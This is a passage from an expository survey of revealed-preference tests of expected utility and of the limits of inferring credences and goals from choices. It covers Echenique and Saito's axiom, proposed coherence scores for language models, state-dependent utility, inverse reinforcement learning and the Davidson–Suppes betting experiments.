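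Next, the agent buys (2, 3) at prices (5, 1). The same steps give odds of 5 · u′(3)/u′(2), which is at most 5. The agent's credence in rain is therefore between 2/3 and 5/6, and every value in that range fits both purchases. With two states, the credences that fit a record of this kind always form a single range, unlike those in the example of the concert, the film and the museum. This is because the conditions are linear in the logarithms, so if two values for the odds fit, every value between them does too.

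Now suppose that the second purchase was instead (5, 6) at prices (1, 2). The agent has again bought more of the costlier claim, which is now the dry one. By the same reasoning, its credence in rain is at most 1/3, which contradicts the first purchase. The two purchases still satisfy GARP. The agent spent 8 points on the first occasion, when (5, 6) would have cost 16, so the purchases form no cycle. Some utility function over bundles of claims explains them, but no credence combined with a concave utility for money does.

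### The axiom

Echenique and Saito's condition is called the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility. It applies to every list of pairs of purchased amounts, written (xₜ(s), xᵣ(s′)), that meets three conditions:

1. The first amount in each pair is larger than the second.
2. Each state appears as often among the first amounts as among the second.
3. Each occasion appears as often among the first amounts as among the second.

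For every such list, the axiom requires

∏ pₜ(s)/pᵣ(s′) ≤ 1,

where the product runs over all the pairs. In words, when differences in credence and in the value of a point cancel out, the agent can't be buying larger amounts at higher prices overall. A record of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some credence that gives every state a positive probability, together with some concave and strictly increasing utility function, rationalizes it.

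For the purchases (3, 2) and (5, 6), we can pair the first occasion's three rain claims with its two dry claims, and the second occasion's six dry claims with its five rain claims. Each type of weather and each occasion then appears once on each side. Both price ratios are 2, so their product is 4 and the record violates the axiom.

To see why the list must balance, consider what the equations imply for a single pair:

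u′(xₜ(s))/u′(xᵣ(s′)) = [μ(s′)/μ(s)] × [λₜ/λᵣ] × [pₜ(s)/pᵣ(s′)].

The left side is at most 1 because the first amount is larger, but this limits the prices only if we know the credences and the λs. The agent bought three rain claims at 2 points each and only two dry claims at 1 point each, which is reasonable if it thinks rain likely. On the second occasion it bought six dry claims at 2 points each, though it had bought only two at 1 point each on the first. That is reasonable too, because it had 17 points to spend instead of 8, so a point may have been worth less to it. When we multiply the equations for a balanced list, every credence and every λ appears equally often in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and only the prices remain.

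That argument shows that an agent maximizing subjective expected utility satisfies the axiom. To prove the converse, Echenique and Saito use a theorem related to the separation theorem that gave the condition for same-prize bets. If the linear program has no solution, some weighted combination of its conditions is contradictory, and the weights give a balanced list that violates the axiom.

If the observer knows the probabilities of the states, the test becomes stricter. Echenique explains that we can then divide each price by the probability of its state, and only the occasions have to balance.

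### What risk aversion adds

Concavity makes this test more restrictive, although it added nothing to the test in Afriat's theorem. Echenique and Saito give an example in which an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). Rain claims cost the same both times and the agent bought more of them on the second occasion, so concavity requires λ₂ ≤ λ₁. Dry claims cost half as much on the second occasion, yet the agent bought none, which requires 2λ₁ ≤ λ₂. Since both λs are positive, no credence combined with a concave utility function fits these purchases.

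But an agent with a different utility function could make these purchases. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.6. It needs €2 for the bus or €8 for a taxi, and has almost no use for amounts in between. Let walking have utility 0, the bus 1 and the taxi 3. On the first occasion it has 6 points and can't get €8 in either state, so it makes sure of the bus. On the second, it buys eight rain claims, because a 60 per cent chance of the taxi has an expected utility of 1.8, compared with 1 for being sure of the bus. The agent maximizes subjective expected utility, but it fails the test because its utility function isn't concave.

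Without concavity, the first-order condition isn't enough, because a purchase can be better than its near neighbours and worse than something further away. In 2020 Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou published the GRID method, which compares each purchase with finitely many alternatives instead of the infinitely many in its budget. We list every amount of money that any of the purchases would pay in some state, and add zero. For the last example the list is 0, 2 and 8. We then compare each purchase with the affordable combinations of the listed amounts. If some increasing utility for those amounts makes each purchase at least as good as all such combinations, and better than any that would have cost less, then some continuous, increasing utility function makes each purchase the best in its whole budget.

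The method works because we can choose a utility function that rises steeply just before each listed amount and is nearly flat elsewhere, like the utility of the agent that needs a bus or a taxi. An amount between two listed ones is then worth little more than the lower one, so unlisted amounts can't make an alternative better than the actual purchase.

If the observer knows the credences, the conditions are linear in the utilities of the listed amounts. If not, the conditions again multiply credences by utilities, and taking logarithms no longer helps, so the observer has to try one set of credences after another, as with bets.

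Dropping the assumption of risk aversion also greatly weakens the conclusions about credence. The purchase of (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) still shows that the agent thinks rain more likely than dry weather. If it thought dry weather at least as likely, (2, 3) would have been at least as good, and would have cost 7 points instead of 8. The economist Larry Epstein used this kind of argument in 2000 to derive a test for whether an agent's choices are based on a single credence, whatever its attitude to risk. But the purchase of (3, 2) no longer shows that the credence in rain is at least 2/3, and the purchase of (2, 3) at prices (5, 1) no longer limits it. Any credence in rain between 1/2 and 1 fits both purchases with a suitable utility function, so the range of 2/3 to 5/6 depends on the assumption of risk aversion.

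### Choices between lotteries with known probabilities

When the options are lotteries with stated probabilities, an observer can test expected utility without using prices or assuming risk aversion. The difference between two lotteries' expected utilities is a sum of unknown utilities, each multiplied by a known number. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, point out that the observer can therefore test expected utility exactly on any finite list of choices between such lotteries, using a linear program. The test runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

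The test builds on a condition that Peter Fishburn published in 1975. For each choice, we subtract the probabilities of the rejected lottery from those of the chosen one, prize by prize. Some utility function fits the record if and only if no weighted average of these lists of differences is zero for every prize. In the version of Allais's choices described earlier, the first choice gives differences of 0.11 for one million dollars, −0.10 for five million and −0.01 for nothing. The second gives −0.11, 0.10 and 0.01. Their average is zero for every prize, so no utility function fits. A program that checked only the classical axioms against these two choices would find no violation, because those axioms apply to comparisons that the observer never saw.

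Even when a test of expected utility is easy to compute, the experiment may be unable to detect violations. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if the experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 every possible set of answers fits expected utility, because each question introduces new prizes whose utilities the observer can choose to suit the answer. They checked choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, and found that none of its participants could have violated expected utility. When they also assumed that more money is better, 2,035 of the 4,741 participants had faced questions on which they could fail the test, and 414 of those participants failed.

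### What people buy

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, designed an experiment for the test that assumes risk aversion. They chose that test because the GRID method is hard to compute for subjective expected utility. Participants made 20 choices, dividing 100 tokens in each between two accounts that paid out in different events. In one version, the events depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions. In another, they depended on whether a simulated stock price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The middle event (a yellow chip or a steady price) counted towards one account in half of the questions and towards the other account in the rest. To be consistent with subjective expected utility, a participant's choices in both kinds of question therefore had to fit a single credence.

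The participants were 127 students in California, who did both versions, and a broader sample of 501 American adults, who did only the stock version. These are the shares whose choices fitted each theory exactly:

| Participants and task | Some utility function | Subjective expected utility | Maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, stock price | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Students, coloured chips | 66.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
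| American adults, stock price | 44.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Most of the students, and a little under half of the broader sample, were consistent with some utility function, but almost nobody was consistent with subjective expected utility. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers applied GARP separately to each set of ten questions and subjective expected utility to all 20 together. Small mistakes don't seem to explain the failures, because Echenique and colleagues found that credences or utilities would have to shift a lot between choices to fit the theory. Most participants bought less of a claim when it became relatively more expensive, as the theory predicts, but they didn't respond strongly enough to fit it.

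An agent that maximizes maxmin expected utility has a set of credences and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Economists developed the theory to explain why people avoid bets with unknown chances. In this experiment, it accounted for the choices of only one more person than subjective expected utility did.

*Ever since Ellsberg* reports more room for such theories. It analyses the experiment described earlier, in which 154 people divided budgets among three assets. Participants knew that one asset had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two-thirds probability was split between the other two. The study used the GRID method, which doesn't assume risk aversion, and scored each theory with a version of the CCEI.

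No participant's choices exactly fitted expected utility with equal credences for the three states, and other credences did no better on average. Half of the participants scored at least 0.96 for maximizing some utility function, but only 28.6 per cent scored above 0.9 for expected utility. Keeping the equal credences but dropping the expected-utility formula raises the share above 0.9 to 44.8 per cent. Also letting the division of credence between the two states with unknown chances vary from choice to choice raises it to 68.2 per cent. One participant almost always bought equal amounts of the two claims with unknown chances, which removes any exposure to those chances. This person scored 0.943 for maximizing some utility function but only 0.660 for expected utility.

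People depart from the expected-utility formula even when they have no credences to form, so unknown chances aren't the whole explanation. In a parallel experiment, 168 people knew that all three assets had the same chance, and their scores for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those of the first group. But for many of those who faced unknown chances, a single credence also described their choices poorly.

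### A score for language models

Andrews proposed in 2026 that researchers apply Echenique and Saito's test to language models. A researcher would describe some states of the world to a model, give it a budget and prices for claims on those states, and ask how it would divide the budget. After many rounds with different prices, the researcher would compute a score for the whole record. Developers could report this score as an evaluation or use it as a penalty in training. Andrews also suggested describing the same problem in several ways, so that a model loses points if its answer changes with the wording.

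A pass-or-fail result is too crude for training, so Andrews defines an index E that ranges from 0 to 1. The axiom compares two amounts whenever the first is larger. A weakened version compares them only if the first is still larger after we multiply it by e, a number between 0 and 1. E is the largest e at which the record passes this weakened version. It equals 1 exactly when the record satisfies the original axiom, and the penalty is 1 − E. At fixed prices, and as long as the model buys some of every claim, a small change in its purchases produces only a small change in E. An earlier index, which Echenique and colleagues used in their experiment, depends only on the order of the amounts, so it often stays the same when the purchases change and gives training no direction.

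For the agent that bought (3, 2) and then (5, 6), the violation depends on counting three claims as more than two and six as more than five. The second comparison no longer holds when e falls to 5/6, so E is about 0.83. For the agent that needed a bus or a taxi, E is 0.25, because the violation persists until eight claims no longer count as more than two. Yet this second agent has a definite credence and utility function, while no single credence explains the first agent's purchases. A low score may therefore indicate a taste for risk instead of confused beliefs, and a researcher would need the GRID method to tell the two apart. Training a model to raise its score would push it towards risk aversion as well as coherence.

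Andrews wrote in August 2026 that tests of this kind on language models' choices "appear not to exist". The risk task that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 had nearly the right form, but its prompt stated the chance that each account would pay out, so the choices could test only expected utility with known probabilities. A researcher who wanted to test whether a model's purchases reflect its own credences would have to use states whose chances the prompt doesn't give, such as tomorrow's weather.

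## Ambiguities that no further choices would remove

More questions would narrow many of the identified sets described so far, but some ambiguities would remain even if the observer knew what the agent would choose from every possible menu.

The most familiar ambiguity is in the zero and unit of utility, which are set by convention. Utilities therefore don't show whether one agent wants €100 more than another does, and the sign of a utility has no meaning. This ambiguity is harmless, since scales that differ only in their zero and unit describe the same agent. The other ambiguities affect what an observer can conclude about an agent's credences, its goals or its behaviour in new circumstances.

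### Trading credence against utility

Savage's theorem yields a unique credence only if an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, and values money equally in both. Another has credences of 0.8 and 0.2, but values money 0.625 times as much as the first agent does if it rains and 2.5 times as much if it stays dry. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5, the two agents give every act the same expected utility and would make the same choices from any menu.

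Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general formula. Suppose a credence P and a utility u fit an agent's choices, and P gives every state a positive probability. Take any other credence Q that does so too, and let the utility of outcome x in state s be

uₛ(x) = [P(s)/Q(s)] · u(x).

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with credences P and utility function u. Let Q be any other credences that give every state s a positive probability, and let uₛ(x) = u(x) · P(s)/Q(s) be the utility of outcome x in state s. Then Σₛ Q(s) · uₛ(f(s)) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s)) for every act f, so both descriptions predict the same choices. An agent that bets as if it were 99 per cent sure of rain could therefore have a credence of 0.01 in rain, if it values money far more in rain than in dry weather.

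The credences we attribute to an agent can depend even on which currency we assume has a constant value to it. In an example that Baccelli adapts from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues, €1 will buy $1 if one party wins an election and $2 if the other does. An agent values money in proportion to its amount, and doesn't mind which party it bets on for a prize of $100. It would therefore value a €100 bet on the second party twice as much as a €100 bet on the first. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to it whoever wins, its credence in each result is 1/2, but if we assume this of a euro, its credence is 1/3 that the first party will win and 2/3 that the second will. Both descriptions predict all its bets correctly.

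Robert Aumann put a more serious case to Savage in a letter. A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer tries to learn from the man's bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. Suppose the utility of x euros is x if she lives, and he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

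If her death would make him more cautious, so that x euros had a utility of √x, his bets would conflict. He would rather win €100 if she lives than if she dies, but he would rather win 25 cents if she dies than if she lives. If her death would turn him into an ascetic who preferred less money to more, his bets would also violate Savage's axioms. In both cases, the observer could detect the violation from his bets.

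But suppose that if she died, he would carry on and enjoy everything half as much, so that x euros had a utility of x/2. His bets would satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the observer would wrongly conclude that his credence in success was 2/3. If he would instead be too devastated to care about money at all, the observer would conclude that he was certain she would live.

His bets show that he gives a positive probability to any event in which the size of a prize affects his choices. They also show how gains in different states compare once we multiply the utility of each gain by his credence in that state, which is enough to predict his other bets. But as Baccelli points out, they don't show which of two events he thinks more likely. They also don't show whether he wants his wife to live. If we add the same amount to the utility of every outcome in which she lives, the value of every bet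 rises equally, and his choices stay the same.

If we assume risk aversion, a finite record can sometimes show that utility depends on the state. Echenique and Saito weaken their axiom to allow a different concave utility for money in each state, by requiring the two amounts in each pair to belong to the same state. Purchases of (3, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 6) at prices (1, 2) pass this weaker test, though no single credence and concave utility for money could explain them. They fit an agent for which each dry claim adds 1 to expected utility, while each rain claim adds 2 up to the fourth and 0.5 after that. No record could show that utility doesn't depend on the state, because the formula above always gives another description in which it does.

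### Attempts to separate credence from utility

Savage replied to Aumann that the outcomes should include the state, as in "€50 and my wife has died". Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem then requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that leads to "€50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation fails. Ramsey's method also assumes that a prize's value doesn't depend on the state. It starts from an event that the agent is equally willing to bet on or against, but such an event has a credence of 1/2 only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens.

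The economist Edi Karni and his colleagues add a second kind of question, in which the agent ranks hypothetical lotteries with stated chances over combinations of state and outcome, such as an even chance of "€50 and she has lived" or "€100 and she has died". The stated chances replace the agent's own credences, so these rankings reveal only its utilities. Using both kinds of question, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler 1980) derives credence and utility together without assuming any relation between preferences in different states.

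For example, the husband's actual bets may show that an extra euro if his wife lives is worth twice as much to him as an extra euro if she dies. Suppose the first euro would also be worth twice as much to him if he knew the chances were even. Then his actual credences must be even. If the two euros would instead be worth the same to him at even chances, his actual credence in her survival must be 2/3.

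Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution in a similar way. But Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, point out that the choice of this distribution is arbitrary, so the resulting credence may not be unique. The system that began with Karni and Schmeidler does yield a unique credence, but it relies on hypothetical rankings that aren't choices. The husband has to compare a prospect he would face with one set of beliefs to one he would face with another, and Baccelli notes that nobody ever makes such a choice.

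Drèze relies only on observable choices, but looks for ones that change the agent's credences without changing its utilities. In his example, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and may meet a storm. Taking on a crew would make the boat less likely to lose its mast, and waiting for tomorrow's weather forecast would change the probability of a storm.

For example, suppose tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be good or bad. We offer the sailor one extra payment if there is a storm and another if there isn't, but the offer takes effect only after one of the two forecasts. If the payment in calm weather were worth more to him, he would want the offer to depend on the good forecast, which makes calm weather more likely. If he doesn't mind which forecast it depends on, the two payments must be worth the same to him. We can then ask which payment he would rather have. If he picks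 the payment in a storm, he thinks a storm is more likely than not.

This method assumes that the sailor accepts the stated chances of the forecasts, and that neither a forecast nor his own actions change how much he values an outcome in a given state. With more states, the forecasts and actions must also shift the probabilities in as many independent ways as there are states. Drèze thinks many situations, perhaps most, won't meet this condition. Letting an agent influence events can also make its bets harder to interpret. An archer who stands to win €100 by missing a target may miss on purpose, no matter how good he thinks his aim is.

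Agents that don't maximize expected utility can be easier to interpret. A maxmin agent, for example, has a set of credences and may use different ones to evaluate different acts. Baccelli shows that if these credences vary enough, no alternative utility that depends on the state but not on the act fits all the agent's choices. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, likewise finds that credences and utilities are often unique when agents don't maximize expected utility. For an agent that does maximize expected utility, additional ordinary bets don't remove the ambiguity.

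Researchers usually assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. For many bets this is reasonable, since €10 is presumably worth the same to most people whether a coin lands heads or tails. It is much less reasonable for the husband, or for Baccelli's political expert, who expects a candidate to win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. Her bets would suggest that she expects him to lose.

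One could also defend the assumption as the simplest that fits the data. That is a good enough reason for an observer who only wants to predict bets, because all the descriptions that fit make the same predictions. But an observer who wants to learn what an agent believes needs a reason to think that this prize is worth the same to this agent whichever way the event turns out, and the bets can't provide one.

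### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision, which he published in 1965, avoids impossible acts. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will go for a walk", by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. If P is its credence and V measures desirability, then for any two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

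V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Even a complete ranking of infinitely many propositions may leave the agent's credences open. Let a proposition that is certain to be true have desirability 0, and choose any number c that makes 1 + c · V(A) positive for every proposition A. The following functions then give the same ranking as P and V:

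P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · V(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + c · V(A)).

The product of credence and desirability is the same as before, because the factor 1 + c · V(A) cancels. For example, with c = 1/2:

| Weather | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Cloudy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rainy | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

In the first description, the agent thinks sun and rain are equally likely. In the second, it thinks sun is three times as likely as rain, but dislikes rain more than it likes sun. In both, it ranks "sunny or cloudy" above "cloudy", and "cloudy" above "cloudy or rainy".

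The two descriptions agree on the relative likelihood of equally desirable propositions, because the change multiplies their credences by the same factor. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the credences are unique, since any c other than zero would make the factor negative for some proposition.

### Other rules for combining credence and utility

A complete set of choices also leaves open how the agent combines its credences and utilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that preferences that fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability. He replaces each credence P with 9P + 1, which ranges from 1 to 10. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather become 6.4 and 4.6, which add up to 11, although a certain event gets 10. If the agent subtracts 1 from each degree of belief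 before multiplying it by a utility, every act gets nine times its expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices.

This may be just a change of scale, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott asks when such descriptions differ in more than notation.

We can change the utilities in the same way. Suppose an agent's utilities for three prizes are 0, 1 and 2. We could instead assign the prizes 1, 2 and 4. We would then say that the agent raises each prize's number to the power of its credence in the state that yields the prize, and multiplies the results. This gives 2 raised to the power of the expected utility, which ranks acts in the same order. The step from the second prize to the third is now twice the step from the first to the second, although the original steps were equal. So the ratios of steps,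 which stay the same when we change the zero and unit, still depend on the expected-utility formula.

If an agent would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather, and the prize is worth the same to it in either weather, then it thinks rain is more likely under both Zynda's description and this one.

### Goals without an assumption of rationality

All of these rules assume that the agent chooses what it wants most. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planner contains all the person's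 biases and mistakes.

Even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, any reward function can explain it when paired with a suitable planner, because some planner produces that policy whatever the rewards are. For example, a person who always chooses a concert over a film may prefer concerts and choose well. They could also prefer films but always pick the option they like less, or have no preference and go to concerts out of habit.

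This ambiguity matters for a program meant to help the person. Whatever the program does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the program can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest explanation. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A planner that ignores rewards takes barely more code than the policy itself. A realistic description must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, so they expect it to be longer. Reversing both the planner and the rewards, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want, adds only a few symbols.

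These results are only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and for any given description, some contrived language would make it the shortest. The argument that realistic descriptions are longer is also less secure than the basic theorem. The shortest way to generate human behaviour might be to simulate a person with ordinary desires and biases, in which case a realistic description would be only slightly longer. But the reversed description would still be almost as short.

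Every description gives the same policy, so the observer can still predict what the person will do. To learn what the person wants, the observer has to assume something about the planner. Inferring credences and utilities from choices already requires one such assumption, that the agent maximizes expected utility. People make subtler assumptions about each other when they treat a chess player's blunder as a mistake rather than a wish to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

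### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Knowing an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict it in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this even under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent maximizes expected utility according to a causal model of the world, and this model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment. The observer can measure the agent's utility and has unlimited data on those results.

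In their example, an AI system chooses a treatment to make as many patients well as possible. We can picture five equally common types of patient, though neither the system nor the observer can tell which type a patient is:

| Type | Blood pressure | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Unwell | Well |
| 2 | Poor | Unwell | Well |
| 3 | Poor | Well | Unwell |
| 4 | Good | Well | Well |
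| 5 | Poor | Unwell | Unwell |

Treatment B makes 60 per cent of patients well and treatment A only 40 per cent, so the system prescribes B. Now suppose all the patients also take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the data don't show how the other 60 per cent will respond. On one causal model that fits all the data, 80 per cent of patients would now get well with B and 20 per cent with A. On another, 40 per cent would get well with B and 80 per cent with A. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment the system will prescribe.

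Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after an intervention like this one. When the system has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out A if and only if

P_B(good, well) > P_A(good, well) + P_A(poor).

The left side is the share of all patients who have good blood pressure without the second drug and get well with B. It is the lowest recovery rate the system could expect from B. The right side is the highest it could expect from A, since everyone whose blood pressure was poor might now recover. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so A remains possible. The same calculation for B compares 0.2 with 1, so B remains possible too.

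The observer can sometimes make a firm prediction if the second drug changes little. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure. If 80 per cent of all patients had good blood pressure and got well with B, and 60 per cent did with A, then B would cure at least 80 per cent and A at most 70 per cent. Every grounded system that maximizes recoveries would then prescribe B.

Observing the system in further environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues show that if the system learns only that something has changed the patients' blood pressure, and not what the change is, the observer can't rule out any decision.

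The conclusions also weaken if the system's goal differs slightly from the one the observer measures. In the original example, B's expected recovery rate could be lower than A's by at most 0.4. If the system uses its own definition of recovery, and we know only that it includes at least 90 per cent of the patients we count as recovered, the limit rises to 0.64. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to ours, the data don't limit the difference.

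The system's choices leave some of its beliefs undetermined, even in the original environment. One definition of fairness depends on whether a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Suppose 60 per cent of the patients in one group recover with a treatment. The system might believe that none, all or still 60 per cent of them would have recovered if they had belonged to the other group. Bellot and colleagues prove that its behaviour is compatible with each of these beliefs.

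## Choosing questions and assumptions that narrow the set

An observer who wants to learn an agent's credences from its bets has to assume that a prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens, because no choices could establish this. Even then, most choices between bets with different prizes constrain credences and utilities only jointly, but a well-chosen set of questions lets the observer measure some utilities first and then use them to measure credences.

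### Ramsey's strategy

*A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) sets out Ramsey's method in three steps. The observer finds an event that the agent thinks is as likely as not, uses bets on this event to compare utilities, and then uses the utilities to measure the agent's credences in other events.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 in some event. One bet pays x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another pays z if it happens and w if it doesn't. Every prize has the same chance, so the credence cancels. If the agent takes the first bet, then u(x) + u(y) is at least u(z) + u(w), or

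u(x) − u(z) ≥ u(w) − u(y).

The choice therefore compares two differences in utility, which choices between sure outcomes can't do. Earlier, we couldn't tell whether an agent that always picks the larger of two sums from €1 to €10 values every extra euro equally or cares mostly about getting at least €2. We could find out with a single question, by asking it to choose between an even chance of €1 or €10 and an even chance of €2 or €3. An agent that values every extra euro equally would choose the first bet, and one that cares mostly about getting at least €2 would choose the second.

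For the third step, the observer offers similar bets on a new event and varies one prize until the agent switches. At that point the two bets have the same expected utility, so the credence p in the new event satisfies

p/(1 − p) = [u(w) − u(y)] / [u(x) − u(z)].

### An event as likely as not

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes tried this on 19 male students at Stanford in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955). The students had come to do odd jobs for a dollar an hour, but agreed to gamble with their two dollars of pay instead.

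Even the first step was difficult, because most people in pilot studies preferred betting on one side of a coin to betting on the other, and they had similar preferences between odd and even numbers on a die. The researchers finally had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. They rotated it with two similar dice that had different syllables, because a run of the same syllable temporarily changed what people expected.

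If a participant must choose between two syllables that pay the same and bets on ZOJ, he may be indifferent or he may be sure that ZOJ will come up. The researchers therefore added a cent to one of the bets. Suppose a participant can win 5¢ on ZOJ or 6¢ on ZEJ, and loses 5¢ if he is wrong. He bets on ZEJ. When the extra cent is on ZOJ instead, he bets on ZOJ. If utility is roughly proportional to money over this small range, his odds for ZOJ must lie between 10/11 and 11/10, which puts his credence between 0.476 and 0.524. Larger stakes with the same extra cent would narrow the interval. All 19 participants bet on whichever syllable had the extra cent.

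### Measuring utilities in cents

The researchers gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of 1. They then looked for four more amounts, c, d, f and g, that would continue the scale in equal steps. In this table, "or" means an even chance of each amount, and the last column shows one participant's results.

| Amount | Bets that should be equally good | Utility | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
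| c | 6¢ or c; a sure loss of 4¢ | −3 | −11¢ to −10¢ |
| d | d or c; 6¢ or −4¢ | 3 | 11¢ to 12¢ |
| f | d or f; 6¢ or c | −5 | −18¢ to −15¢ |
| g | g or f; 6¢ or −4¢ | 5 | 14¢ to 18¢ |

This participant valued going from a 6¢ win to an 11¢ or 12¢ win as much as going from a 4¢ loss to a 6¢ win.

The researchers could observe only the point at which a participant switched, so each amount has bounds. To find the lower bound on f, for example, they offered an even chance of 12¢ or x against an even chance of 6¢ or −11¢. In the case they describe, the participant refused the bet containing x when x was −20¢ or −18¢ and took it at −17¢ and −16¢, so the lower bound was −18¢. The true f couldn't be lower because, for d and c, the researchers had used the ends of the earlier intervals that made the bet containing x look best. A second series with the opposite ends gave the upper bound.

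This reading of the answers requires a participant to choose the same way whenever he faces the same question, unless he is exactly indifferent. These participants nearly always did. In an earlier experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee counted a person as indifferent when he accepted a bet half the time. That allows for inconsistent choices, but they also assumed that people's credences matched the true chances.

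Each interval depends on the ones before it, so the uncertainty grows. One participant's c was known to within a cent, but his g could be anything from 10¢ to 23¢. Mistakes grow too. If utility is proportional to money, the correct values of c, d, f and g are −14¢, 16¢, −24¢ and 26¢, but an observer who wrongly sets c at −15¢ will get 17¢ for d, −26¢ for f and 28¢ for g.

Davidson and colleagues asked extra questions to catch such mistakes. For instance, an even chance of 6¢ or f should be as good as an even chance of −4¢ or c. With f at −26¢, this makes c −16¢, which contradicts the original −15¢. They were particularly suspicious of c, because it came from the only comparison in the table between a gamble and a sure amount, and someone who enjoys gambling would accept a worse c. For about a third of the participants, they adjusted c by a cent or two and measured the other amounts again.

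Fifteen of the 19 participants passed all the checks. Of the other four, two had been reluctant to gamble at all, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The adjustments and the wide intervals made the checks easier to pass, so these results are weaker evidence for expected utility than passing an exact test would be. But the measurements were fairly stable. When eight participants repeated the experiment days or weeks later, the old and new intervals overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons, and four of the six exceptions came from one person.

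For 12 of the 15 people, no utility proportional to money fitted the bounds, so an observer who assumed proportional utility in order to measure credences would have been wrong about most of them.

### From utilities to credences

Seven participants then bet on a four-sided die with a different syllable on each side. One bet paid d if a named syllable came up and w if it didn't. The other paid c if the syllable came up and 6¢ if it didn't. The researchers varied w to find where the participant switched. With the utilities from the table, the bets are equally good when

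6p = (1 − p)(1 − u(w)).

Someone with a credence of 1/4 in the syllable would switch when w had a utility of −1 (a loss of 4¢), and someone with a credence of 0.2 would switch at −0.5.

The researchers repeated the measurement with two other sets of prizes, since a credence shouldn't depend on the stakes. For five of the seven participants, the three resulting intervals had some values in common:

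- 0.23 to 0.27
- 0.19 to 0.21
- 0.17 to 0.18
- 0.13 to 0.23
- 0.21 to 0.24

Four of the five therefore seemed to give the syllable a credence below its true chance of 1/4. These bounds aren't as strict as the ones on utility, because the researchers estimated utilities between the measured ones by drawing straight lines. They regarded the credences mainly as an illustration of the method.

The method also has practical drawbacks, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Different people face different questions, because each offer depends on earlier answers. The observer has to find outcomes that are equally spaced in utility, which is feasible with money but hard with holidays or jobs. Participants may notice that the experimenter is searching for their switching point. Refusing a bet led to a better version of it and all the choices counted, so a participant who understood the system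 could have gained by refusing bets they would otherwise have accepted.

### Axioms for a finite set of outcomes

Davidson and Suppes give twelve axioms for this kind of measurement. Ramsey's theory requires infinitely many outcomes and Savage's requires infinitely many states, but these axioms can hold with finitely many of both. The agent must rank the outcomes, and the outcomes must be equally spaced, meaning that the agent is indifferent between the corresponding even-chance bets. The agent's attitude to an event must not depend on the stakes. If one event can't happen without another, the agent must be willing to bet at least as much on the second. None of the axioms involves comparing a gamble with a sure thing, so a taste for gambling as such doesn't distort the results.

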